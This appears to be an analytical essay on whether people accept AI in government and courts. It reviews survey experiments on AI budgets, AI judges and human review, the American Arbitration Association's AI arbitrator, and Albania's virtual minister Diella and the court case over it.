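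Half of the participants read that an AI had proposed sites, using technical and geographical data and information on the local population and its acceptance of wind power. The other half read that a council of citizens had chosen them. In both versions, the regional authority had to approve the proposal. The council scored 0.23 points higher on input legitimacy, on a five-point scale. The researchers found no difference in throughput legitimacy, in whether people expected the process to achieve its goals, or in whether they accepted the decision. For throughput, the gap was 0.01 points, and the data were precise enough to make a gap of more than about 0.1 unlikely.

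This is a better result for AI than it first appears, because respondents compared the AI with a more participatory procedure than they would normally get. German planning authorities do not routinely use citizens' councils. Lünich and colleagues think the gap in input legitimacy might be smaller if the comparison were with ordinary administration. The AI did take account of local opinion, but only as data, and respondents apparently did not regard that as equivalent to a discussion among citizens. Since the two arrangements differed in more than the presence of AI, the experiment cannot isolate the effect of AI itself. It also had no group in which AI decided alone.

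Few Germans had favoured AI in political decisions when a survey asked about the idea in general. Lünich and colleagues suggest that the ratings were even because people judge more pragmatically when they read about a specific tool with a specific purpose. The final decision also stayed with a public authority, whereas respondents to a general survey can imagine AI replacing politicians altogether.

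The experiment also tested whether an emergency makes people readier to accept AI. Theorists of "securitisation" argue that people accept measures they would otherwise reject once politicians have persuaded them that something threatens their survival. Half the respondents read a quotation in which Robert Habeck, then Germany's economics minister, described energy as a weapon. Those who read it noticed the security theme, but it did not change their ratings of either arrangement. Russia had invaded Ukraine five months earlier and Germans were already worried about gas supplies, so those who did not read the quotation may have had the same concerns. The result is therefore little evidence of how people would react to a new emergency.

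Acceptance of the decision depended far more on people's attitudes to wind power than on who chose the sites. With other traits held constant, a one-point difference in attitudes to wind power was associated with a 0.88-point difference in acceptance. Replacing the AI with a citizens' council changed acceptance by an estimated 0.06 points, which could be chance. Engel's participants had paid for a say mainly to get the result they wanted, and these respondents also seem to have judged a decision largely by whether they liked its outcome. People who trusted AI more were also more inclined to find the AI-assisted process fair and to accept its decision.

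### How much a human in the decision is worth

In both German experiments, AI did well when elected politicians or a public authority made the final decision. This suggests that keeping a person involved could be enough to make AI acceptable. Horvath, James and colleagues (2023) measured how much human involvement adds to acceptance, compared with other features of a system, in *Citizens’ acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*. In December 2019 they surveyed 2,143 people in the UK about software for processing applications for work visas and residents' parking permits.

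The study used a conjoint experiment, in which respondents choose repeatedly between two options whose features the researchers have combined at random. With enough choices, researchers can estimate how much each feature raises or lowers the chance that people pick an option, averaged over all the other features. Every system included an algorithm. The share of the decision made by an official varied from none to 75 per cent, and the systems also differed in accuracy, cost, openness and the right to appeal. Each respondent judged visa systems and one of two kinds of parking scheme, in which officials had either little or a lot of discretion over who got a permit.

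| Change in the system | Work visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm is right 99% of the time instead of 80% | +18 | +15 | +11 |
| Processing costs £100 instead of £10 | −8 | −18 | −18 |
| Applicants cannot appeal | −9 | −11 | −12 |
| No information on how the algorithm works | −3 | −5 | −3 |
| Officials make 75% of the decision instead of none | +4 | +3 | +1 |

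Each figure is the change, in percentage points, in the chance that people chose a system. Accuracy and cost mattered most, and the right to appeal mattered much more than the official's share of the decision. Of the three figures for human involvement, only the one for visas is statistically significant at the 5 per cent level. When officials had a lot of discretion over parking permits, respondents seemed to prefer that they make only 25 per cent of the decision, but that estimate is not significant either. One possible reason is that people worry about favouritism when an official can choose whom to help. With a few exceptions, people were no more tolerant of an inaccurate, opaque or expensive system when an official had a larger share in its decisions.

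These results seem to conflict with Starke and Lünich's, where putting politicians back in charge removed most of AI's disadvantage. But the two experiments meant different things by human involvement. Politicians who receive a draft budget from an AI can reject or rewrite it, and readers understand that power. An official making 25 per cent of a decision about a parking permit is much harder to picture, and the description does not specify who would prevail if the official and the algorithm disagreed. People may value human involvement because it gives someone the power to overrule the machine, which a right of appeal also does. Weber listed a right of appeal among the features of legal-rational authority, and British respondents seem to have wanted one for decisions made by software too.

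The subject of the decision matters too. Issuing a parking permit is a routine application of rules, while setting a budget means dividing money among competing interests. This difference is consistent with Pickering and colleagues' finding that people are warier of AI in complex tasks. They also cite surveys by Haesevoets and colleagues (2024), in which the British public strongly preferred to have AI analyse information or make a recommendation and leave the decision to an official. In Japan, Aoki (2021) found that people trusted AI-assisted decisions more when told that humans remained involved.

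Starke and Lünich think respondents may have accepted the combined arrangement because politicians could change what the AI proposed. They compare this with Dietvorst's finding that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can adjust its forecasts a little. But Dietvorst's participants made the adjustments themselves, whereas citizens have to rely on politicians or officials, who may not make them. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, point out that formal human oversight can fail because officials lack time and resources, or because they defer to a machine's output without checking it, which is known as automation bias.

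An AI could in this way gain a great deal of power without anyone regarding it as an authority. If officials approved nearly all its proposals, it would in effect be making the decisions, while citizens accepted them because they believed officials were making them. The legitimacy would belong to the officials, who could lose it if people discovered how little they did. Respondents may notice when human approval is a formality, since the AI-only budget in Starke and Lünich's experiment fared poorly even though two senior politicians had signed it. In real government, citizens find it much harder to tell how carefully someone has read a document before signing it.

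### More trust, less control

Wuttke and colleagues studied how using AI affects a government's standing, treating the use of AI as a problem of delegation. Someone who delegates a task to a more knowledgeable agent gains the agent's skill but finds it harder to check the work or take the task back. Governments have this problem with ministries and contractors. Wuttke and colleagues argued that AI makes it worse because its reasoning is hard to assess, its decisions are hard to contest, and governments that lose their human staff come to depend on it.

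The researchers recruited 1,198 people in the UK through Prolific, an online service that pays research participants. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering tax, welfare benefits and assessing the risk of releasing a defendant on bail. For each subject, respondents read a randomly chosen version in which either humans did the work, as at present, or AI did routine parts of it with clear benefits. Some AI versions added a paragraph on one of the three problems. After each description, the researchers asked about trust in government and loss of control on scales from 1 to 7.

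When respondents read a text that mentioned only AI's benefits, their trust in government rose from 3.21 to 3.71. Their sense of losing control also rose, from 4.14 to about 4.50, as they felt more strongly that "anonymous forces" made decisions affecting their lives. Both effects appeared in all three areas of government.

The gain in trust may come more from the expected efficiency than from the use of AI. Respondents who read about AI also read about its benefits, and no group read about human officials achieving the same improvement. One of the two trust questions was whether the government could be relied on to make "quick and good decisions", which is close to the benefits described in the text. But the AI itself probably made respondents feel less in control, since a description of better service should not have that effect.

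When the description included a warning about one of the three problems, trust fell below the level for human officials, and the loss of control rose to between 5.36 and 5.43. Between 66 and 71 per cent of respondents then wanted the state to use less AI, whereas about 45 per cent had wanted it to use more when the description did not mention AI. Wuttke and colleagues call this pattern "failure by success". A government introduces AI because it works, its use spreads, and people become aware of problems they had not considered while it was new.

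The experiment cannot show that this will happen. Respondents answered questions immediately after reading a paragraph about a serious risk, which did not mention how a government might deal with it. Real users of an AI service would learn about its faults over years, while also having their own good and bad experiences and hearing the government's defence. The researchers' preliminary test with 301 people does suggest that the warnings worked as intended, since those who read that AI decisions were difficult to challenge were less likely to think they could effectively challenge an unfair decision by the state.

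The result most relevant to AI's authority is that respondents felt a loss of control even under favourable conditions. If they had come to see the AI as a rightful decision-maker, they would presumably not have felt that anonymous forces were taking over. A person can feel bound by a court or a parliament without controlling a particular decision, but she knows who made it and by what right.

### Acceptance when the decision goes the wrong way

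Neither the polls nor these experiments imposed a loss on anyone. Starke and Lünich's respondents lost no money through the EU budget they were asked about. Horvath asked British residents about visas for foreigners applying to work in Britain, so they were choosing a system for other people. The wind-power experiment came somewhat closer to imposing a loss, because some respondents disliked turbines, but the sites were hypothetical and nobody was told that a turbine would be built beside their house.

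Some people harmed by real automated systems have challenged them. Starke and Lünich describe American cases in which automated systems falsely accused people of fraud, excluded them from food programmes or cut their disability benefits, leading to lawsuits against federal and state governments. Pickering and colleagues report that legal challenges and public concern about fairness led to the suspension of automated systems for detecting welfare fraud in the Netherlands. These cases do not cleanly test whether people accept AI, because the claimants were often contesting errors and would have had reason to sue if a human had made them. They show at least that people harmed by a decision look for someone to hold responsible, and that they sue the government rather than the software.

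Waldman and Martin (2022), cited by Lünich and colleagues, found that human mistakes damaged the perceived legitimacy of a decision more than algorithmic mistakes did. Dietvorst had found that people lost confidence in a model more quickly than in a human forecaster after seeing both make errors. The two findings are compatible if people hold a human official morally responsible for a mistake but lower their opinion of a machine's competence. They might then be less angry at an algorithm than at an official but still want to stop using it.

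The political scientists' test of legitimacy is losers' consent, and Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026), in *AI and Collective Decisions*, built a system intended to increase it. The AI gathers people's experiences and presents them to others, so that those who lose can see why others disagreed with them, but it makes no decisions itself. The researchers ran a randomised experiment with 181 paid online participants on three disputed questions about work: raising the minimum wage, considering race and gender in hiring, and giving domestic workers priority over foreign ones.

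An AI first interviews people by voice for about 45 minutes about their lives, their experience of the issue and their opinions. A language model then uses the transcript to estimate, from 0 to 100, how strongly each person would support a given proposal. Participants vote on the proposal and explain their vote. Next they see a chart that shows each person interviewed as a small figure, placed by predicted support and by how much relevant experience they described. Participants who had been interviewed can find themselves on the chart and object if the prediction is wrong. The system asks everyone to explore three people with different views, listen to clips of their voices and guess how they would vote. Finally, participants see the result of a majority vote, with a short justification.

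Fulay and colleagues randomly assigned whether participants did the interview and whether they saw the chart. All participants encountered decisions that went against their stated preferences. Those who saw the chart still found the process more legitimate, reported more trust, and understood other people's views better than those who did not. They also considered people who disagreed with them more rational and more worthy of respect. The chart did not consistently make them more curious about others or more willing to engage with them, and it sometimes drew attention to how divided the group was.

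These results support Tyler's account of procedural justice and are consistent with the wind-power experiment, where an AI that used local opinion as data scored lower on input legitimacy than a council of citizens who talked to one another. Fulay's chart also turned opinions into data, but it let participants hear the people behind them. Fulay's experiment was small and paid participants to complete the steps. Its online policy vote had no effect on anyone's wages or job, so disappointed participants had no practical reason to resist the result.

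The participants who accepted losing were also accepting a majority vote, which has long been seen as a legitimate procedure. Nobody was asked to accept a decision because an AI had made it, although AI had considerable influence over what participants heard because it interviewed people, predicted their opinions and selected which voices to present.

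## Experiments on AI judges and the first AI arbitrators

Courts depend on people accepting rulings that go against them. According to Tyler, people accept such rulings more readily when they think the procedure was fair. If people believed that no machine could give them a fair procedure, courts that used machines as judges might lose some of this acceptance. In *Having Your Day in Robot Court*, the law professors Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia (2022) tested whether ordinary Americans think a machine judge can be fair.

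### Three cases that John Smith loses

Each participant read one short story in which a decision went against a 25-year-old named John Smith. In one, he asks for a refund on a $2,500 camera because he believes the lens has a smudge. In another, police have found four pounds of marijuana in his car, and he asks for bail until his trial. In the third, he has pleaded guilty to manslaughter after waving a gun during a bank robbery and frightening a teller, who died of a heart attack. He receives the maximum sentence of 15 years. The cases differ in their stakes and in the kind of judgement they require. The refund depends on a physical fact, bail on a prediction, and the sentence on an assessment of blame.

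The researchers then varied three features at random:

- Either a human or an algorithm made the decision. In both versions, participants read that the decision-maker was highly accurate.
- John either had a hearing or did not. When an algorithm decided, he spoke to a computer that transcribed his words, and the algorithm used the hearing to assess his credibility and emotions.
- The decision was either interpretable or not. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart that anyone could retrace to see how much each factor had counted. In the other version, the reasoning was rigorous but too complex to describe in simple terms.

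In September 2020, an online recruitment service supplied 1,710 participants chosen to resemble the American population in age, gender, race and politics. They rated the fairness of the procedure on a scale from 1 to 7. On average, they rated algorithms 0.47 points lower than humans. A hearing raised the rating by 0.30 points and an interpretable decision by 0.31.

A second study in March 2021 had 5,086 participants and used only the bail story. It was larger because the researchers wanted to test whether a hearing helps a human judge more than it helps an algorithm. The gap between the human judge and the algorithm was 0.58 points in this study.

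| Average fairness rating in the bail study, from 1 to 7 | Human judge | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| No hearing | 4.59 | 4.08 |
| Hearing | 4.95 | 4.30 |
| Decision not interpretable | 4.60 | 4.06 |
| Decision interpretable | 4.94 | 4.32 |

A hearing before the algorithm made the procedure seem fairer, though it may add less than a hearing before a human judge. The hearing raised perceived fairness by 0.23 points for the algorithm and 0.36 for the human judge. In the first study, the gains were 0.13 and 0.47. The difference between the two gains was not statistically significant in either study.

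Chen and colleagues call their remedy "algorithmic offsetting". An algorithm that held a hearing and gave an interpretable decision did about as well as a human judge who did neither. But when the human judge also held a hearing, the human's lead was about as large as before. Better procedure can raise the standing of a machine court, but not to the level of a human court that follows the same procedure. The remedy would help most where people now get no hearing, for example because hearings cost too much to hold in every case.

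The researchers asked about fairness, which is related to legitimacy but narrower. A participant could think the algorithm had treated John fairly and still deny that it had any right to jail him. Participants were also judging a stranger's loss rather than their own, so the results are at best indirect evidence of losers' consent.

### Procedure and the judge's not being human

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller thought that judging differs from other ways of settling a dispute because the affected party takes part by presenting proofs and reasoned arguments. Jeremy Waldron, another legal philosopher, argues that such procedures respect people by treating them as having their own view of how the law applies to them. Psychologists have found that people value the chance to speak even when it has little influence on the result, as long as they feel heard. On these grounds, a hearing before a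 machine ought to be an empty ritual, but Chen and colleagues also cite research in which people applied social rules to computers while knowing that the rules did not fit. For example, people rated a computer more gently when the computer itself asked for the rating.

The hearing effect suggests that ordinary procedural justice applies, at least in part, to machine judges. To explore why the algorithm was still at a disadvantage when the procedure was the same, the researchers asked participants how often they thought the decision-maker was right, whether it had considered all the relevant facts, whether it had understood John's perspective, and whether John would feel he had a good opportunity to make his case. They then used mediation analysis, a statistical method for estimating how much of an effect is explained by an intermediate belief. In the bail study, beliefs about accuracy accounted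 for 29 per cent of the algorithm's disadvantage, beliefs about thoroughness for 27 per cent, beliefs about understanding for 12 per cent, and beliefs about the opportunity to speak for only 2 per cent.

On this evidence, people rated the algorithm less fair mainly because they thought it less competent, despite having just read that it was highly accurate. Chen and colleagues infer that the gap could shrink, or even reverse, if algorithms proved more accurate than judges. Their method relies on the strong assumption, which they acknowledge they cannot verify, that nothing else shapes both the beliefs and the fairness ratings. They adjusted for trust in legal authorities, but a participant who dislikes the idea of a robot judge might give it low marks on every question. Accuracy is also hard to demonstrate in much of a judge's work. A court can find out whether defendants on bail came back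 for trial, but no later event shows whether 15 years was the right sentence.

### A human with the last word

*Mitigating the judicial human–AI fairness gap* (Chen, Hermstrüwer and colleagues, 2026) added a condition missing from the 2022 experiments, in which a judge used an algorithm's advice. In two experiments, 7,651 participants evaluated sentencing, bail and arbitration decisions made by a human, by an algorithm, or by a human who reviewed an algorithm's recommendation and kept the final say. Overall, the algorithm's disadvantage disappeared when a human made the final decision, even if the human barely checked the recommendation.

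Demir, Rose and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Human, and Hybrid Judges*, found a similar pattern among 264 participants. People rated an AI judge's decisions as less fair, both in procedure and in how they treated the person concerned, but viewed joint decisions much as they viewed human ones. The experiment was small and could easily have missed a modest difference between joint and human decisions, but the larger study supports the same conclusion.

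These results are stronger than those on officials and parking permits, where Horvath found that a larger human share in the decision added little. They also differ from the EU budget experiment, in which the signatures of two senior politicians did not restore legitimacy to an AI's budget. One possible reason is that people already accept that a judge may decide a case alone, but expect politicians to debate a budget. If so, a judge's approval could confer legitimacy that the politicians' signatures could not.

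Chen and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which a nominal human check makes a flawed algorithmic process look legitimate. The same danger arises when officials approve nearly everything an AI proposes.

In the 2026 study, human review closed the gap completely among White and conservative participants but only partly among Black liberals. The Tinbergen Institute's *Mitigating the Judicial Human-AI Fairness Gap* (2025), a seminar summary of the project's first experiment, adds that the gap between robot and human courts was smaller among Black participants than among White ones. Both findings would make sense if some Black Americans expect less fairness from human judges, since a human reviewer would then reassure them less. The researchers' summaries do not report whether this is the reason.

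The human advantage did not clearly depend on the type of case. In 2022 it was 0.35 points for the camera refund, 0.41 for bail and 0.56 for the manslaughter sentence. Chen and colleagues had thought people might accept an algorithm more easily for the refund. The figures fit this, but the differences between them could be due to chance.

Since John always lost, these studies cannot show how the outcome affects opinions of the judge. *Factors Influencing Perceived Fairness in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020), a survey experiment about algorithms outside the courtroom, found that people's fairness ratings depended more on whether they personally got a good result than on whether the algorithm was described as strongly biased against particular groups. Someone facing prison might therefore judge a robot court much more harshly than participants who read about John did, and someone it acquitted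 might overlook serious faults.

### The AI arbitrator in practice

Arbitration is a private alternative to court in which the parties agree to let someone else settle their dispute with a binding decision, called an award. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association, which has administered such cases for nearly a century, introduced what it calls an AI arbitrator for construction disputes between two parties. The service handles only low-value cases that an arbitrator can decide from documents alone. According to Mondaq's *International Arbitration*, the association developed the system with QuantumBlack, the AI arm of the consulting firm McKinsey, and trained it on more than 1,500 past construction awards. Experienced arbitrators and construction lawyers helped refine it.

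Both parties have to opt in, or the case goes to a human arbitrator in the usual way. National Law Review's *The AI Arbitrator Is Here* (2026) describes the process. The claimant uploads evidence and legal authorities, the system drafts editable descriptions of them, and the other side files its response. After a check for conflicts of interest, the association assigns a human arbitrator, to whom either party may object. The system then summarises the case, and both parties check the summary and comment. The human arbitrator reads the summary and comments and confirms the structure that the AI will use for its legal analysis. Finally, the system drafts an award, and the arbitrator reviews the reasoning and outcome, revises them if necessary and finalises the decision.

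The name "AI arbitrator" is therefore misleading. The American Arbitration Association (2025) says the AI does not decide cases on its own. Dechert's *Arbitration* (2026), a law firm's briefing, confirms that the human arbitrator issues the final award and is responsible for it. This arrangement matches the hybrid courts in the experiments, which participants rated about as fair as human ones.

The association claims, based on its own early testing, that the system cuts costs by 35 to 45 per cent and time by 20 to 25 per cent compared with ordinary documents-only construction cases. Evidence of actual use is much weaker. Trend Hunter's *American Arbitration Association AI Arbitrator Is Now Available* (2026) mentioned a first official case in March 2026, but the article was written with AI assistance and is weak evidence even that this case took place.

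In spring 2026 the association still planned to extend the system to other types of dispute later that year. It had also announced a Resolution Simulator, due in June, which uses the same technology to give one party a non-binding forecast of how a dispute might end. In September it started an "ambassador" programme to examine AI in dispute resolution. According to Law360's *American Arbitration Association CEO Departs After 3 Years*, the association's president and chief executive, Bridget McCormack, was due to step down on 2 October. She had promoted the AI arbitrator as a way to make justice faster and more accessible.

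The American Arbitration Association has also surveyed arbitration professionals with the legal technology company Jus Mundi. Its *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that those who use AI regularly trust it significantly more than those who do not. The title implies that use builds trust, but people who trust AI are also more likely to start using it. The survey covers professionals, not the parties bound by the awards.

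### What the parties agreed to

A builder who opts in, loses and pays may be keeping her word, or she may expect a court to enforce the award. Neither motive requires her to believe that the software has a right to judge her. She could think that no machine should judge anyone and still choose this one because it is cheaper. In Beetham's account, her agreement helps to make the arrangement legitimate, whatever her motive. But she consented to a procedure that a well-known institution runs and a human arbitrator signs, so any legitimacy the AI has in her eyes comes from them.

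Unlike the parties to an arbitration, a criminal defendant never chose the court. Her belief in its right to judge has to partly replace the agreement that gives an arbitrator authority. A clear test of AI's legitimacy would therefore look at people who lost before an AI they had not chosen. In arbitration, the nearest substitute would be to compare how often losers challenge awards drafted by AI and awards written by humans, and how often they opt in again. Nobody outside the association can yet make that comparison because so little information about use is public.

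Formal agreement may do little to make a procedure seem fair. In the camera story, the shop's purchase terms required John to use arbitration, and participants rated this procedure lowest of the three, whether a human or an algorithm decided. Chen and colleagues suggest that people may distrust private arbitration itself, though the stories differed in other ways too. A construction company that opts in to a new service has consented more fully than a shopper who accepts standard terms.

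Lawyers also dispute how much work the parties have agreed to leave to AI. In Mealey's International Arbitration Report's *International Arbitration Experts Discuss The Use Of An AI Arbitrator*, the lawyer Omer Er argues that consent must be explicit and informed, with disclosure of how far the AI was involved and what data it learned from. Without that, he expects losing parties to challenge awards by arguing that the arbitrator improperly delegated the decision. He wants the arbitrator to actively edit the AI's draft rather than merely endorse it. A Canadian decision has already set aside an arbitral award for overreliance on AI. Law360's *AI Use In Arbitration Faces Red-Line Questions* called the ruling apparently novel and raised the question of how anyone could detect such reliance when the award contains no obvious errors.

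### The accountability objection

Many critics would reject a machine judge even if its procedure were excellent and everyone had agreed to it, partly because they think it could not be held responsible for its rulings. A prisoner can name the human judge who sentenced them. Others can criticise that judge, reverse the ruling or, in serious cases, remove the judge from office, and the judge has to live with the decision. Engineers can correct a program or switch it off, but these critics see that as repair rather than accountability, because a program has no reputation or conscience.

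Another part of the objection is that a prison sentence condemns what a dangerous person did as well as keeping him away from others, and the person who passes it ought to know what losing 15 years means. The Nation (2026) wrote that robot judges "are not deliberating; they're just computing", and that they cannot make a litigant feel that anyone has listened. Paar (2026) argues in *Justice Not Found* that a system can sound like a judge when it presents facts and states the law, without actually judging.

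Advocate Magazine's *Courts will use AI to decide cases. Then what?* argues that a machine would lack conscience, meaning the capacity to see that a legally correct result is unacceptable and to look for another way. It also concedes that conscience rarely matters. A dispute over an unpaid construction invoice seldom needs it, so the objection is much weaker against the AI arbitrator than against a machine that passes sentences. But a case that looks routine can turn out to need conscience, so someone has to notice when it does.

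Defenders of machine judges can reply that litigants may care less about the judge's inner life than about getting a hearing and being treated like everyone else. In 1977 the legal scholar Anthony D'Amato suggested that computers might seem more impartial than human judges if nobody had programmed them to be biased, since they would give the same result on the same facts whatever the litigant's race or wealth. Critics now worry that systems trained on past decisions will learn the biases in them, and Er raises this concern about the 1,500 construction awards.

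The evidence on being heard partly supports this reply. Participants viewed the algorithm more favorably when it held a hearing, and doubts about John's chance to speak explained almost none of the algorithm's disadvantage. Yet holding a hearing closed less than half of the gap between the algorithm and a human judge who held none. A machine may have a better chance in documents-only arbitration, because there is no oral hearing to replace. Parties who check the AI's summary of their case can see whether it captures their argument before anyone decides, which might make them feel better heard than sending their papers to an arbitrator would.

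The experiments are less informative about consistency. Participants valued interpretable decisions, which were described partly as decisions where anyone could work out how a change in the facts would alter the result. That is close to a guarantee that like cases are treated alike, but it also makes a decision easier to understand and check. Participants were never told that one judge was more consistent than another, so the experiments did not test whether litigants would prefer a consistent machine to an erratic human.

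If the worry about punishment drove public opinion, the human advantage should have been much larger in the manslaughter case than in the camera case. It was an estimated 0.20 points larger, but given the margin of error, the true difference could be anywhere from about 0.65 points larger to 0.25 points smaller. The study therefore doesn't clearly support this explanation, but it is too imprecise to rule it out.

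The findings on human review fit the demand for responsibility better than the demand for understanding. If participants had wanted someone to deliberate over John's fate, a thorough review should have reassured them more than a brief one. They seem to have cared mainly that a person had the final say. They may have wanted someone to answer for the decision, or assumed that even a quick look would catch a serious mistake.

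## Albania's virtual minister and AI candidates for election

The American Arbitration Association calls its software an arbitrator, although a human signs every award. In September 2025 the Albanian government went further and named a piece of software a minister. Prime Minister Edi Rama promised that the system, called Diella after the Albanian word for the sun, would award public contracts in place of people. This seemed to be the first time a state had put a machine in office, but a year later Albania's Constitutional Court concluded that Diella held no office.

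### From online assistant to minister

Diella began as an assistant on e-Albania, the government's online portal for public services, and later joined the cabinet, according to Shehu's *World's first virtual minister in court in Albania* (2026). The National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI in Albanian) manages the portal and the state's databases and IT systems. It recruited Anila Bisha, an actor with a career of almost 40 years, to provide the assistant's face and voice. In a television interview reprinted in NOA's *Aktorja Anila Bisha padit Këshillin e Ministrave dhe AKSHI-n për ‘Diellën’* (2026), she said she had talked for half an hour without a break so that the developers could capture the movement of her mouth. She also recorded five hours of text for users to hear.

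The assistant did clerical work. According to 24 Ore's *Ministrja Diella prezanton modelin e ri të Prokurimeve të Përqendruara*, a November 2026 government video narrated by the avatar claimed more than 3 million interactions since January 2025 and over 160,000 documents issued with an electronic seal. A new version lets people ask for a service in ordinary language. Rama recalled that Albanians once had to queue and pay a bribe for a birth certificate, which they now get free with a click, as 24 Ore's *Rama* reported. People may well be grateful, but giving someone a certificate they are already entitled to leaves nobody worse off, so people had little reason to ask what right Diella had to act.

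On 11 September 2025 Rama presented Diella to an assembly of his Socialist Party as a member of his new cabinet. According to MercoPress' *Albania appoints AI minister to handle tenders* (2025), Diella would manage and award all public contracts, removing humans from the bidding process and making it "100% free of corruption". Semafor's *Albania appoints first AI minister to oversee public procurement* called Diella the first AI that a government had publicly appointed as a senior official. It suggested that procurement might suit AI, because the work depends on analysing costs and applying rules, but added that the human oversight was unclear.

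The legal documents went less far than the announcement. President Bajram Begaj appointed Rama prime minister in a decree of 12 September and appointed the Council of Ministers, Albania's cabinet, in another of 15 September. Both decrees made the prime minister responsible for setting up and running a "virtual minister" for artificial intelligence. A later court case concerned whether the virtual minister was also a member of the cabinet.

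On 18 September the avatar addressed parliament from a large screen. The Greek newspaper Ta Nea writes that Diella has faced critics, even in parliament, who consider it inadequate because it is not human. Shehu emphasizes how much Diella's role had changed, from a digital assistant that answers technical questions to a minister that speaks for the state, even if other people write the script.

Rama later announced that Diella would have 83 "children", one for each Socialist member of parliament. NOA reported that they would replace the members, but *Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, a note by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes them as assistants. They would transcribe sessions, brief members on debates they had missed and suggest replies to opponents. The government expected them to be working by the end of 2026.

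### What the system did in procurement

There is no public evidence that Diella has chosen the winner of a tender. In February 2026 the IT expert Besmir Semanaj told Shehu that nothing public showed Diella had become an autonomous decision-maker, and that nobody outside knew whether its developers had trained it as an independent system. Shehu described Diella as a chatbot working within defined limits.

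Rama's later statements support this. In March he set 2027 as the deadline for bringing AI into procurement, a reform that Albania needs for its bid to join the European Union. NOA's *Rama* (2026) quotes him as saying that the country still fell short of EU standards. In May, eight months after announcing a minister who would award every contract, he acknowledged that people might think Diella had done its work and gone to sleep. He said in Albeu's *Ka më shumë akses në kontratat publike* that Albanian experts had since written 450 pages of technical specifications, that the World Bank had just approved them, and that the government was now ready to start building the system.

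In November 2026 Rama presented a new model of centralised procurement in which AI would analyse risks and prepare documents. Diella would manage a virtual file on each business, so companies would no longer have to collect the same papers for every bid, according to Albeu's *Rama on the new procurement model*. He also announced a second system, Gjoni, for a range of procurement processes, and said the two together would have much greater control. But he called a tender process run entirely by AI a dream that his government was working on.

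Officials therefore kept the decisions that matter to a bidder. The biggest change Rama could point to was in who ran the tenders. In May he said that a central purchasing body now ran them, with no involvement from ministries or ministers, and that more companies were winning contracts relative to the number of tenders. Moving contracts from politicians to a specialised office is an old remedy for favouritism and doesn't require AI. Any improvement by then could not have come from the AI procurement system, because nobody had built it yet. If tenders do become less corrupt after 2027, it will be hard to tell how much the software contributed.

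### The argument that a machine cannot be corrupted

Rama recommended Diella because, he said, technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals. Ta Nea quotes these remarks, which he made to the New York Times in January 2026. Rama also described Albania as a country of cousins, where it is difficult to be completely fair and transparent. Ta Nea puts the population at 2.3 million, so an official in charge of a tender may well know some of the bidders.

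The argument is that people corrupt an official through personal ties, gifts or threats, which all depend on something the official cares about. By this reasoning, a program that awards contracts would have no motive to look at anything but the bids, because software has no family to favour, no use for money and nothing to lose.

This is a strong claim to legitimacy because it relies on a standard that people already accept. Few Albanians would publicly defend awarding contracts to relatives. Rama was in effect offering a machine as a purer example of Weber's impersonal official. In Beetham's terms, he was appealing to a shared belief about which qualities make someone fit to hold power. To accept the argument, people need only believe that the machine has no interests of its own, not that it is wise or judges bids better than an expert.

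But the people who control the software do have interests. Someone has to write the criteria, supply the data and maintain the program, and a bidder who cannot bribe the machine can try to bribe them. This might be more rewarding than bribing an ordinary official, since one hidden change could affect every tender. Careful records of each step would make such a change easier to discover, depending on who can inspect them. The decrees made the prime minister responsible for running Diella, so voters who suspect his government of favouritism have little reason to be reassured by it.

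An AI official's lack of fear is an advantage when gangsters make threats, but it also means that the threat of prison, which helps keep human officials honest, would have no effect. Punishment could therefore deter corruption only if a person could be held responsible.

Being incorruptible also does not give someone the right to decide. An honest foreigner with no connections in Tirana would have no right to award Albania's contracts unless someone with the power to appoint him had done so. Rama's argument could explain why an authority might choose to use a machine, but the machine's right to decide would still have to come from somewhere else.

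### Signs of office and custom

The government gave Diella signs that Albanians associate with rightful authority, starting with the title of minister. On the government's website, Diella's picture appeared in the first row of the cabinet, next to those of Rama and his deputy, according to Radio Nacional's *Ankesa për Diellan, Gjykata rrëzon kërkesën e aktores Anila Bisha*. The avatar wore traditional Albanian folk costume and spoke in parliament with the Albanian and EU flags behind it.

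In Weber's terms, Diella's title and flags belong to legal-rational authority and its costume to traditional authority. The costume links a machine with no past of its own to the nation's history. Its face and voice came from a familiar actor, who already had the public's attention. These are all borrowed sources of legitimacy, although it is hard to tell how much acceptance Diella gained from them.

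Rama also contradicted the argument for a machine minister when he joked that Diella was his daughter and very loyal to her father. A minister without relatives was supposed to prevent nepotism in Albania, but the prime minister was presenting it as part of his family. An opponent could easily take the joke as an accurate description of who controlled the system.

In February 2026 the World Governments Summit in Dubai gave the Diella project an award for forward-looking government, choosing it from more than 1,500 entries. The award was for innovation, so we can infer little from it about whether Albanian bidders would accept a decision from Diella.

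In Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*, Rama hoped that people would come to believe there were "rightful winners and deserving losers", which is losers' consent almost by definition. He expected that the losers would first want to check every page of the process for themselves, and promised that they could, because it would remain open to manual audit. He thus expected people to be convinced by checking rather than by the machine's reputation for honesty. Bidders who could verify each award would have good reason to accept it, but their confidence would rest on the evidence in the file, which a human official could also offer.

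### The Constitutional Court's ruling

Thirty-nine MPs from the opposition Democratic Party asked the Constitutional Court to strike down the parts of the two decrees that mentioned the virtual minister. They argued that President Begaj had exceeded his powers by creating a new ministerial structure and giving the prime minister responsibilities that neither the Constitution nor any law provided for, and that this violated the separation of powers and the rules for appointing ministers.

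The Court rejected the request by a majority on 8 October 2026, which left the decrees in force, as Albanian Daily News' *Albania’s Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn ‘Diella’ Appointment* (2026) reported. It published its full reasons on 9 November. 24 Ore's *Zbardhet vendimi për “Diellën”* (2026) and Radio Nacional (2026) describe three steps in them:

- **The type of act.** A group of deputies can ask the Court to review general rules. These clauses were addressed to one person, the newly appointed prime minister, and on the Court's reading they created no new powers or structures. They were therefore not general rules that it could review in this way.
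- **Standing.** The complaint that the president had intruded on the powers of other institutions could count as a dispute over competences. But a fifth of the deputies may not bring such a dispute unless it concerns a power that belongs directly to them, and these deputies had identified none.
- **Eligibility.** The Court can examine whether someone is qualified for an office. The decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers or to any constitutional post, so there was no office-holder to examine.

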